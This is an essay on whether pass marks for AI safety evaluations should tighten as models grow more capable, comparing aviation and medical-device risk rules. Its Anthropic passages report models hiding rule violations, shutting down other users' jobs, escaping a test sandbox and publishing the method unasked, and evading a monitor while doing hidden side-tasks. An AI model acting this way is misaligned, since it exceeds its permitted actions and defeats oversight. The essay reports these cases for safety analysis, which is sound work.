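# Should the acceptable failure rate on safety evaluations tighten as capability rises?

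## What a failure rate measures and why capability might change the acceptable one

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something it should not, such as helping with a weapon or working around a restriction. The result is usually a percentage, and somebody then has to decide what percentage is low enough.

Suppose two models fail the same test 1% of the time. The test gives each model a long programming task and counts a failure whenever the model bypasses an access restriction instead of stopping to ask. One model is an average programmer, and its failures mostly end with it opening a file without permission. The other can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, so one of its failures could end with it controlling a company's network. Should the same failure rate be acceptable for both models, or should the more capable one have to fail less often?

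In June 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its new model Mythos 5 behaved about as well in tests as the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. It also released Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model for general use, and warned that without safeguards people could use Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage.

A system's failure rate is the share of trials in which it does what the evaluation counts as a failure. The pass mark is the highest failure rate an evaluator will accept. The two imagined models have the same failure rate, and the dispute is about the pass mark.

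### What the percentage counts

A failure rate needs a unit, such as failures per prompt, per task, per attack attempt or per hour of operation, and the choice changes the number a great deal. If a model fails on 1% of prompts and a task takes 100 prompts, the chance of at least one failure during the task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming failures are independent. The same calculation applies to an attacker who can try 100 times. Older industries have fixed their units. Aviation sets limits per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

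AI developers have been looser about this. In 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, set itself a limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. These are different tests, because a model that refuses 19 of 20 plain requests may refuse far fewer once an attacker has found a wording that works.

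A failure rate also depends on the setting in which it is measured. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its model Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it, it found clear ones in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its programming tool, all from earlier versions of the model. But it said the rate might be higher in settings where the chance to cover something up is more obvious. Evaluators therefore can't assume that even a very small rate will hold in other settings.

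### From a failure rate to expected harm

Safety standards define risk by the probability and the severity of harm, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt that definition for AI. A failure rate covers only part of it. What is missing is exposure, meaning how many occasions for failure arise in real use over a given period, and severity, meaning how much harm follows when a failure turns into an accident or an attack. If we fix the severity, and count only incidents above some level of damage, a short formula connects the rest:

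H = N × p × q

Here N is the number of risky occasions in a year, p is the failure rate on those occasions, and q is the chance that a failure leads to severe harm. H is then the expected number of severe incidents a year.

A risk limit is a ceiling on expected harm, or on the probability of a given harm, over a stated period. (The AI literature calls it a risk threshold.) If the ceiling is H*, the failure rate has to satisfy

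p ≤ H* / (N × q)

As an invented example, suppose H* is 0.01, which allows one severe incident per century on average. Suppose also that the model is used on a million risky occasions a year, and that one failure in a million leads to severe harm. Then N × q equals 1, and the pass mark is 1%. If a more capable model's failures are ten times as likely to lead to severe harm, the pass mark falls to 0.1%. If people also use the new model ten times as much on risky occasions, it falls to 0.01%. A 1% failure rate, which would just meet the original mark, is a hundred times the new one.

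The weak point of the formula is q, because there have been few severe AI incidents to learn from and estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable risk estimates the main limitation of risk limits for AI. A tenfold error in q changes the permitted failure rate tenfold. The formula is therefore a much more reliable guide to which way the pass mark should move, other things equal, than to what it should be.

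Greater capability also does not raise q in every domain. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) gives the example of a model that improves at offensive hacking: the danger of its use in a cyberattack rises, while the danger that it helps someone make a biological agent hardly changes. If the acceptable failure rate depended on danger, it would therefore tighten for the hacking tests and stay the same for the biology tests.

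### Why a better-behaved model can be more dangerous

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies much the same reasoning to a real model. It notes that a model can cause harm by its own actions only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, and it assesses the two separately. The chance of an attempt corresponds to p, and the chance of success despite monitoring and security to q.

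In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document of test results that accompanies the model, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour came closest to what its developer intended. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained how both could be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. Seasoned guides are more careful than novices, but clients hire them for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, and the added danger can outweigh the extra care.

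Anthropic gave three mechanisms, which all fit into the formula. A more capable model can do greater harm when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding, which raises q or the severity. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, so fewer people catch a failure in time, which also raises q. And because it is reliable in ordinary use, people give it more access and watch it less, which raises both N and q. This last mechanism is the most awkward for anyone setting pass marks, because a good test score itself encourages the extra exposure.

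The incidents support this, though Anthropic observed nearly all of them in earlier versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, and it took down every similar job that other users were running, despite warnings to be careful. A simulated user told another version to escape from a sealed test computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of the model. On tests of the model's tendencies alone, all the versions looked safer than the preceding model, Opus 4.6.

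Anthropic found that misuse succeeded less than half as often with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. The paradox arises because halving the failure rate offsets a doubling of N × q but no larger increase. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic concluded that it would probably rate a later, much more capable model as riskier if that model behaved only as well as Mythos Preview.

### Three rules for the pass mark

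The simplest rule sets the same acceptable failure rate for every model. A Chinese national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has done this since November 2025. It requires providers of generative AI services to ensure that at least 90% of a sample of the model's outputs are free of 31 listed kinds of risk, which allows a failure rate of up to 10% regardless of what the model can do. xAI's 2025 framework also set a fixed limit, requiring a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* observed that this limit did not depend on the model's capabilities or use.

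With a fixed acceptable failure rate, nobody has to estimate q, providers can compare results, and a company cannot get a looser limit by describing its model as harmless. A fixed rate also suits failures whose harm does not grow with capability, such as insulting answers. But it does not account for exposure. A 10% failure rate means 10 bad outputs from a service that produces 100, and 100 million from one that produces 1 billion.

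Another rule, the one used in the invented example, keeps expected harm constant, so the permitted failure rate falls in proportion as danger rises. Its appeal is consistency. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, let a company spread its safety effort evenly across different dangers. But somebody has to estimate N and q, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to estimate them low.

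An even stricter rule for catastrophes lowers the permitted probability faster than the harm grows. The Dutch nuclear authority lowers it a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. It permits an accident that kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10 million, whereas a proportional rule would allow 1 in a million. For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a billion.

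Applied to a pass mark that starts at 1%, with N and q held constant and only the number of deaths per incident changing, the rules come apart quickly:

| Rule | Starting model | 10 times the deaths per incident | 100 times the deaths per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Same expected harm | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Stricter than proportional (Dutch formula) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

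The choice between the lower two rows depends on whether one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each. Someone who counts only deaths will see no difference and prefer the proportional rule, while someone who thinks a society recovers from many small accidents but may not recover from a very large one will want the steeper rule. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible the harm. Existing practice does not settle the matter. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

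Some considerations weigh against a stricter limit. Greater benefits can justify a looser one, and Anthropic cited benefits when it judged that Mythos Preview's promise for defensive cybersecurity outweighed risks it considered manageable. More capable models also sometimes behave better. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable recent models, for example. Better behavior makes a strict limit easier to meet but doesn't justify relaxing it. Finally, a stricter limit is harder to verify, because ruling out a rarer failure takes more trials.

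### The permitted rate, the evidence and the safeguards

Anyone who wants to be stricter with a more capable model can lower the permitted failure rate, say from 1% to 0.1%, or keep that rate and require stronger evidence that the model meets it. A test with no failures in 100 trials and one with no failures in 100,000 both give a measured rate of zero, but only the longer test gives much reason to believe that the true rate is below 0.1%.

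Requiring more safeguards is different from requiring a lower failure rate. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm from a model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or limits on access. A monitor that stops nine failures in ten before they do damage cuts q tenfold, and in the invented example it would bring the permitted rate for the more capable model back from 0.1% to 1%. Safeguards can substitute for a lower failure rate as long as they keep working, which is not a safe assumption. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side-tasks without alerting a monitor.

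As capability rises, developers mostly require stronger evidence and safeguards. Their published policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, rely on capability thresholds, which are described abilities that trigger stricter requirements once a model has them. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for instance, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve companies' policies include capability thresholds and all twelve include safeguards for deployed models. Only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, heavily emphasise quantitative benchmarks.

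A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk limit sets how much harm is too much. A model can cross a capability threshold and stay under a risk limit because few people with bad intentions can reach it or because its safeguards are good. It can also exceed a risk limit without any new ability if enough people use it. When a model crosses a capability threshold, q in the formula has probably risen, but that alone does not determine how far p should fall.

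Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define risk limits, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds for decisions, because evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risk. Companies have been slow to connect their thresholds to risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the policies against risk management in other industries, gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to that definition.

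In 2026 Anthropic began asking for stricter evidence of safety from more capable models. It held Mythos Preview back from its internal programming tools for 24 hours of alignment tests, which it had not required of earlier models, because the model had advanced so far during training. In the *Alignment Risk Update* Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and judged that this standard of rigour was tolerable for Mythos Preview but would be insufficient for more capable models. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic later explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, and it did not cite a higher measured failure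 rate.

Anthropic has matched the strictness of its safeguards fairly closely to its models' abilities. When a user of Fable 5 asks about certain risky topics, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, so any failure there comes from a weaker model. Anthropic tuned this fallback cautiously, and it sometimes catches harmless requests, though it takes effect in under 5% of sessions on average. Opus 5, released a month later, is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level can use it to search source code for vulnerabilities.

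## Airliner systems: a permitted probability for each severity of failure

Anthropic decides how strict to be model by model. Aircraft regulators instead publish a permitted probability for each severity of failure, and they have used much the same figures since the 1970s. The US rule for systems on large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. Its current text comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a regulation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Europe's equivalent is in CS-25, the certification specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The two rules are similar, partly because almost every organisation that commented on the American draft asked the FAA to match the European text.

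### The classes and their limits

The rule applies to failure conditions, not to broken parts. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of faults and mistakes led there. Engineers list the conditions a system could cause and judge how bad each would be. That judgement puts the condition in a class, and the class fixes the highest acceptable probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on how to comply, gives these limits:

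| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, a less efficient crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
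| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity from minor makes the probability limit a hundred times stricter, and manufacturers need stronger evidence to show they meet it. For minor conditions, they need not calculate anything. For major conditions, a good service record with similar equipment is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed safety analysis, usually with both calculation and engineering judgement.

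The regulation states these limits in words, and only the guidance gives figures. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA treats the figures as aids to judgement. A calculated result of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Because component data are imprecise, a result above the limit but within a factor of three of it can still pass for the two strictest classes.

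The average probability of a failure is the number of occurrences predicted over the whole life of the fleet, divided by the total hours flown. But if a failure matters only during landing, for example, the manufacturer has to calculate its probability per flight and may not spread it over hours of cruising, which would make the failure look rarer. An AI developer makes failures look rarer in the same way by averaging them over all of a model's traffic, most of which offers no opportunity for serious harm.

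The scale's highest class also covers all failures that kill two or more people, so a failure that kills two has the same permitted probability as one that kills three hundred. That is tolerable in aviation because an aircraft carries a limited number of people, but a scale for AI would need more classes at the top.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and in later British requirements. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* sets out the reasoning. Historically there had been about one serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. About 10% of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems:

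10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

It seemed reasonable that a new design should do no worse, so the probability of a serious accident from all system failures together should not exceed 10⁻⁷ per hour. The trouble is that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets that total until somebody has analysed every system on it collectively. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

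10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Two of the three inputs were rough estimates from the accident record. The third, the figure of a hundred conditions, was chosen for convenience, and EASA says it was assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, all exactly at the limit, together they would cause one serious accident per million hours, which is the historical rate for all causes combined.

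This bears on capability because newer aircraft have more functions that can fail catastrophically. The FAA began assigning probabilities in 1982 to keep the spread of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely. Strictly, the more such systems an aircraft has, the smaller each one's share of the permitted probability should be. Regulators have kept the share at 10⁻⁹ anyway. The FAA defends this by pointing to the safety achieved in service, which it credits to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as to the probability limits.

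Fleet size raises a similar difficulty. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring during the fleet's life. With 10,000 aircraft the chance is about 39%, and it is hard to say that nobody expects the condition to occur. The verbal definition therefore becomes more demanding as the fleet grows, while the numerical limit stays the same.

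AI developers lack the accident statistics behind this figure, so they cannot use it directly, but they could set a tolerable total probability for a harm and divide it among the ways a system can cause that harm. They would then at least have to state how many such ways they think there are.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

In addition to the probability limit, the regulation forbids any catastrophic condition that results from a single failure. The FAA tells designers to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure the aircraft survives. There are narrow exceptions for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree will not happen, but a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to make that case.

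This rule usefully replaces one claim that nobody could verify with two more modest ones. Suppose a function has two independent channels that both work at take-off and each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit.

The calculation holds only if the two channels fail independently. If just 1% of the failures in one channel come from a cause that also disables the other, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of common causes include a lost power supply, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or design.

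AI safeguards have the same problem. If one jailbreak gets past both a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and a filter that screens its answers, an aircraft engineer would count the two safeguards as a single channel.

The 2024 regulation also covers backups that have failed unnoticed. Where two failures together would be catastrophic and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. It must also show that, if a hidden failure has already occurred, the probability of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. For any one further failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must total no more than 1 in 1,000. The aircraft must still meet the overall limit of one in a billion.

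### Software gets a level instead of a number

The FAA distinguishes errors from failures, though an error can cause a failure. A pump wears out and has a failure rate, whereas a programming mistake is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. The FAA also accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states the system might get into. No test programme could confirm the limit directly, because a billion flight hours is more than 100,000 years of flying.

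Regulators instead require work that makes mistakes less likely to survive. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which an industry committee completed in 2011. It has five levels, and the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft determines which one applies. Each level has a list of objectives for planning, development and checking. Some objectives need independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells software-testing tools, gives these counts:

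| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The amount of work rises most between levels D and C. From level B to level A, the standard adds only two objectives, but twelve more objectives need an independent checker, though published counts of these differ slightly. At the top of the scale, greater strictness mostly means that engineers can approve less of their own work.

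Rapita Systems also prints the failure rates from the aircraft rule beside the software levels, which can be misleading. The limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to the failure condition that the software could contribute to, and completing 71 objectives does not show that the program itself fails that rarely. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should satisfy every objective for their level, but they don't have to measure a failure rate.

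Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, tried to reconstruct why satisfying the standard's objectives should give anyone confidence in the software. They wrote out its implicit reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. (A safety case is an assurance case whose conclusion is that the system is safe.) They found the reasons connecting the evidence to the conclusions hard to discern. They also found that the argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the requirements given to the programmers. Careful developers can therefore build the wrong software if the requirements are wrong, and they will work to too low a level if the people who assess the aircraft put a failure in too low a class.

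### MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what happens when a failure is assigned the wrong severity class. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose angles.

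At first MCAS worked only in certain high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The low-speed version relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, according to the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators on the first of two crashes. A single failure is allowed to cause a major condition, so relying on one sensor was acceptable. The investigators noted that Boeing also didn't have to do the more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design,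 however reliable the sensor was.

The class depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a shaking control column and several alerts. In an earlier simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic, a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020.

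When MCAS became more powerful, its severity class for normal flight stayed at major. An FAA spokesman told *The New York Times* in 2019 that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the increase in power. FAA flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers did not.

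On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, erroneous readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and 346 people died. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event.

The limits in the table were strict enough, but they failed to protect anyone because the function's severity class no longer described what it could do. A severity scale tightens with capability only if somebody reassesses the class whenever a system gains power, with realistic assumptions about what the people around it will notice. The same problem can arise with an AI model when a developer gives it new tools or wider permissions after its evaluation and the old test result still stands.

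The FAA has since tightened its guidance on this point, following a law that Congress passed in 2020. It now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers should also verify that crews will recognise a warning. When they modify an already certified aircraft, they must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The guidance is still weak on crew error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on such errors, so the analysis may assume that pilots respond successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload acceptable.

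### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements and then check the code against them. A machine-learning model gets much of its behaviour from training data, so regulators need additional kinds of evidence.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

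EASA sorts AI systems by how much they take over from people. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems collaborate with one, and Level 3 systems are more automated, with a much smaller human role or none. The 2025 proposal addresses only the first two levels and leaves Level 3 for later, so EASA has not yet proposed a tighter standard for the systems with the most authority.

A good scheme needs to account for both a system's authority and the severity of its failures, because one doesn't determine the other. A system that only advises a pilot can contribute to a crash if the pilot has no time to check its advice, while a fully automatic system can run the cabin lights. In its guidance on Level 1 and 2 machine-learning applications, EASA adjusts the objectives to both the AI level and the criticality of the application. The requirements therefore become stricter as authority rises,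 through more evidence and more human oversight, but EASA has not set a separate permitted failure rate for machine learning.

In a 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA said developers should provide evidence that a system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which they designed it. They should test its robustness, control changes to its configuration and monitor its performance. They should control how they select and label data, and check that the data represent the conditions of use. EASA also called for a clear link to the aviation safety assessment, so the severity classes still determine how much a failure matters.

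The FAA has moved more slowly towards detailed requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with lower-risk uses and matching the rigour of assurance to the risk. It distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in operation. A model that keeps learning is harder to fit to any severity scale, because its capabilities may change without anyone submitting a modification. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft products that contain machine learning.

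## Medical devices: stricter evidence for higher risk, weighed against benefit

Aircraft regulators can set one permitted probability for all catastrophic failures because the worst outcome is much the same on every airliner. Medical devices vary far more. According to Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates more than 190,000 devices, from bandages to pacemakers. The FDA has no general failure rate that all of them must meet. As the danger rises, it mostly demands more evidence and stricter procedures, and it weighs the remaining risk against the device's benefits.

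### What each class has to show

Congress created three classes of device in 1976. The examples in this table come from Sarata, and the requirements mainly from FDA's *Regulatory Controls*:

| Class | Risk | Example | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandage | General controls, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and reports of adverse events |
| II | Moderate | Stethoscope | General controls, plus special controls such as performance standards, patient registries or special labelling |
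| III | High | Silicone gel breast implant | General controls, plus FDA approval before sale |

The special controls can set a numerical pass mark, but they usually apply to only one type of device. Most AI devices are in class II. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counted about 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Most went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For class III, the manufacturer has to develop clinical evidence for the device itself.

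A device's class also depends on how much is known about it. A device of a new type automatically goes into class III, the strictest class, however harmless it may be. The FDA also puts devices there when it lacks the information to tell whether lighter controls would be enough. The maker of a new device with low or moderate risk can then make the case for a lower class through a procedure called De Novo. Under capability thresholds for AI models, by contrast, requirements usually start lighter and tighten when a model is found to have a dangerous ability.

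### Software categories

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published four risk categories for software that is a medical device in its own right. The category depends on how serious the patient's situation is and on what people do with the output:

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical decisions | Output informs clinical decisions |
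|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that analyses brain scans to decide on treatment for an acute stroke belongs in category IV. If a doctor used the same analysis only as background information, it would be in category II. Accuracy doesn't affect the category, so a program doesn't move up just by getting better at its task. It moves up when people give its output a bigger role, which often happens when a program improves.

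The FDA suggested a similar grid for generative AI in August 2026. One axis runs from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the other from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explained that autonomy belongs in a measure of risk because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less human oversight. The FDA suggested that the level of evidence could rise with the risk. But the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) noted that the agency had not said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the three classes.

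Industry's main complaint about such grids applies equally to capability thresholds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns of abrupt jumps, where a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device dramatically changes its obligations. Manufacturers may then design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants requirements to scale in proportion to risk, and it wants clear, objective criteria for placing a device on each axis. These requests conflict somewhat, because a sliding scale needs a much finer measure of risk than a few categories do.

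Manufacturers write the software under IEC 62304, an international standard with three safety classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C software could contribute to death or serious injury. Class B adds requirements for a documented architecture and tests of how the parts work together, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit of the program. As with aircraft software, the standard requires more work at each higher level but sets no failure rate.

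Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer choosing the safety class of its software must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 100%. Only protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on how fast a pump can deliver a drug, can lower the class. An AI developer following this rule would have to assume that its model will misbehave, however low the model's failure rate on tests, and could qualify for lighter requirements only by showing that something independent of the model prevents the harm.

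### Acceptable risk and benefit in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lets each manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. The manufacturer records its criteria in a risk management plan, lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and compares the estimates with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, and then warnings and training.

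If a risk still exceeds the criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, the manufacturer may argue that the medical benefits outweigh it. Similarly, under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks.

Weighing risk against benefit, as device rules do, supports the main objection to tightening limits as capability rises: a more capable system may do enough extra good to justify a higher absolute risk. Suppose an older implant prevents 10 deaths per 10,000 patients and causes 1, while a more capable one prevents 50 and causes 2. A fixed limit of 1 death per 10,000 would keep the newer implant off the market, even though it saves a net 48 lives and the older one saves 9. A limit that tightened with capability would be even worse. Device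 rules would probably allow the newer implant, as they should.

Device regulators attach conditions to this trade-off. Benefit cannot justify a risk that the manufacturer could practicably remove. If an alarm would prevent one of the newer implant's two deaths, the 50 lives saved do not justify leaving it out. The benefit also needs evidence, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions do not count as proof of effectiveness. Anthropic made this kind of benefit-risk argument when it weighed the promise of Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity against its risks. A device regulator would want that benefit measured about as carefully as the risks.

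### IDx-DR: two marks agreed before the trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye and decides, without a doctor reading the images, whether a patient has more than mild damage. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States. Staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's answers.

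IDx, which makes the software, funded the trial. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final.

The researchers had discussed the targets with the FDA beforehand. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears:

| Measure | Target | Level the trial had to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
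|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | Below 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | Below 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The permitted failure rates were therefore 15% for missed disease and 17.5% for false alarms. The limit for missed disease was stricter, which makes sense because a false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist who can correct it. Both limits are much looser than aviation's.

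The statistical test used the lower levels in the table. Since the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, the trial gave good evidence that IDx-DR detects at least 75% of cases, but not that it detects at least 85%. The specificity result was well above both levels. Forty participants lacked a completed expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the 85% target, although the interval would still have excluded 75%. When a system is reported to have "met its pass mark", it therefore matters whether the measured rate met it or the whole confidence interval did.

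The software missed fewer of the serious cases, flagging 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. But with so few patients, the true detection rate for this group could be as low as 86%.

Abràmoff and colleagues also noted that an almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The share of cases missed was about four times as high in the clinic (13% against 3%). They attributed the drop in sensitivity to a more demanding reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients.

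A test that misses one case in eight can still do a lot of good, because the alternative is often no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, and in three earlier studies ophthalmologists detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Suppose 1,000 people have the disease and half of them see an ophthalmologist. If the ophthalmologists detect 73% of cases, they will find 365. If all 1,000 took the IDx-DR test during a routine visit, it would find about 870. Real uptake would be lower, and the software could not use the photographs of about 4% of trial participants, but the test would still find more cases than the ophthalmologists even if many people did not take it.

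*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on detecting diabetic retinopathy, notes that the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects the same disease, through the De Novo route. IDx-DR was the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation, but its autonomy did not put it in the highest risk class.

### Mammography: no worse than existing practice

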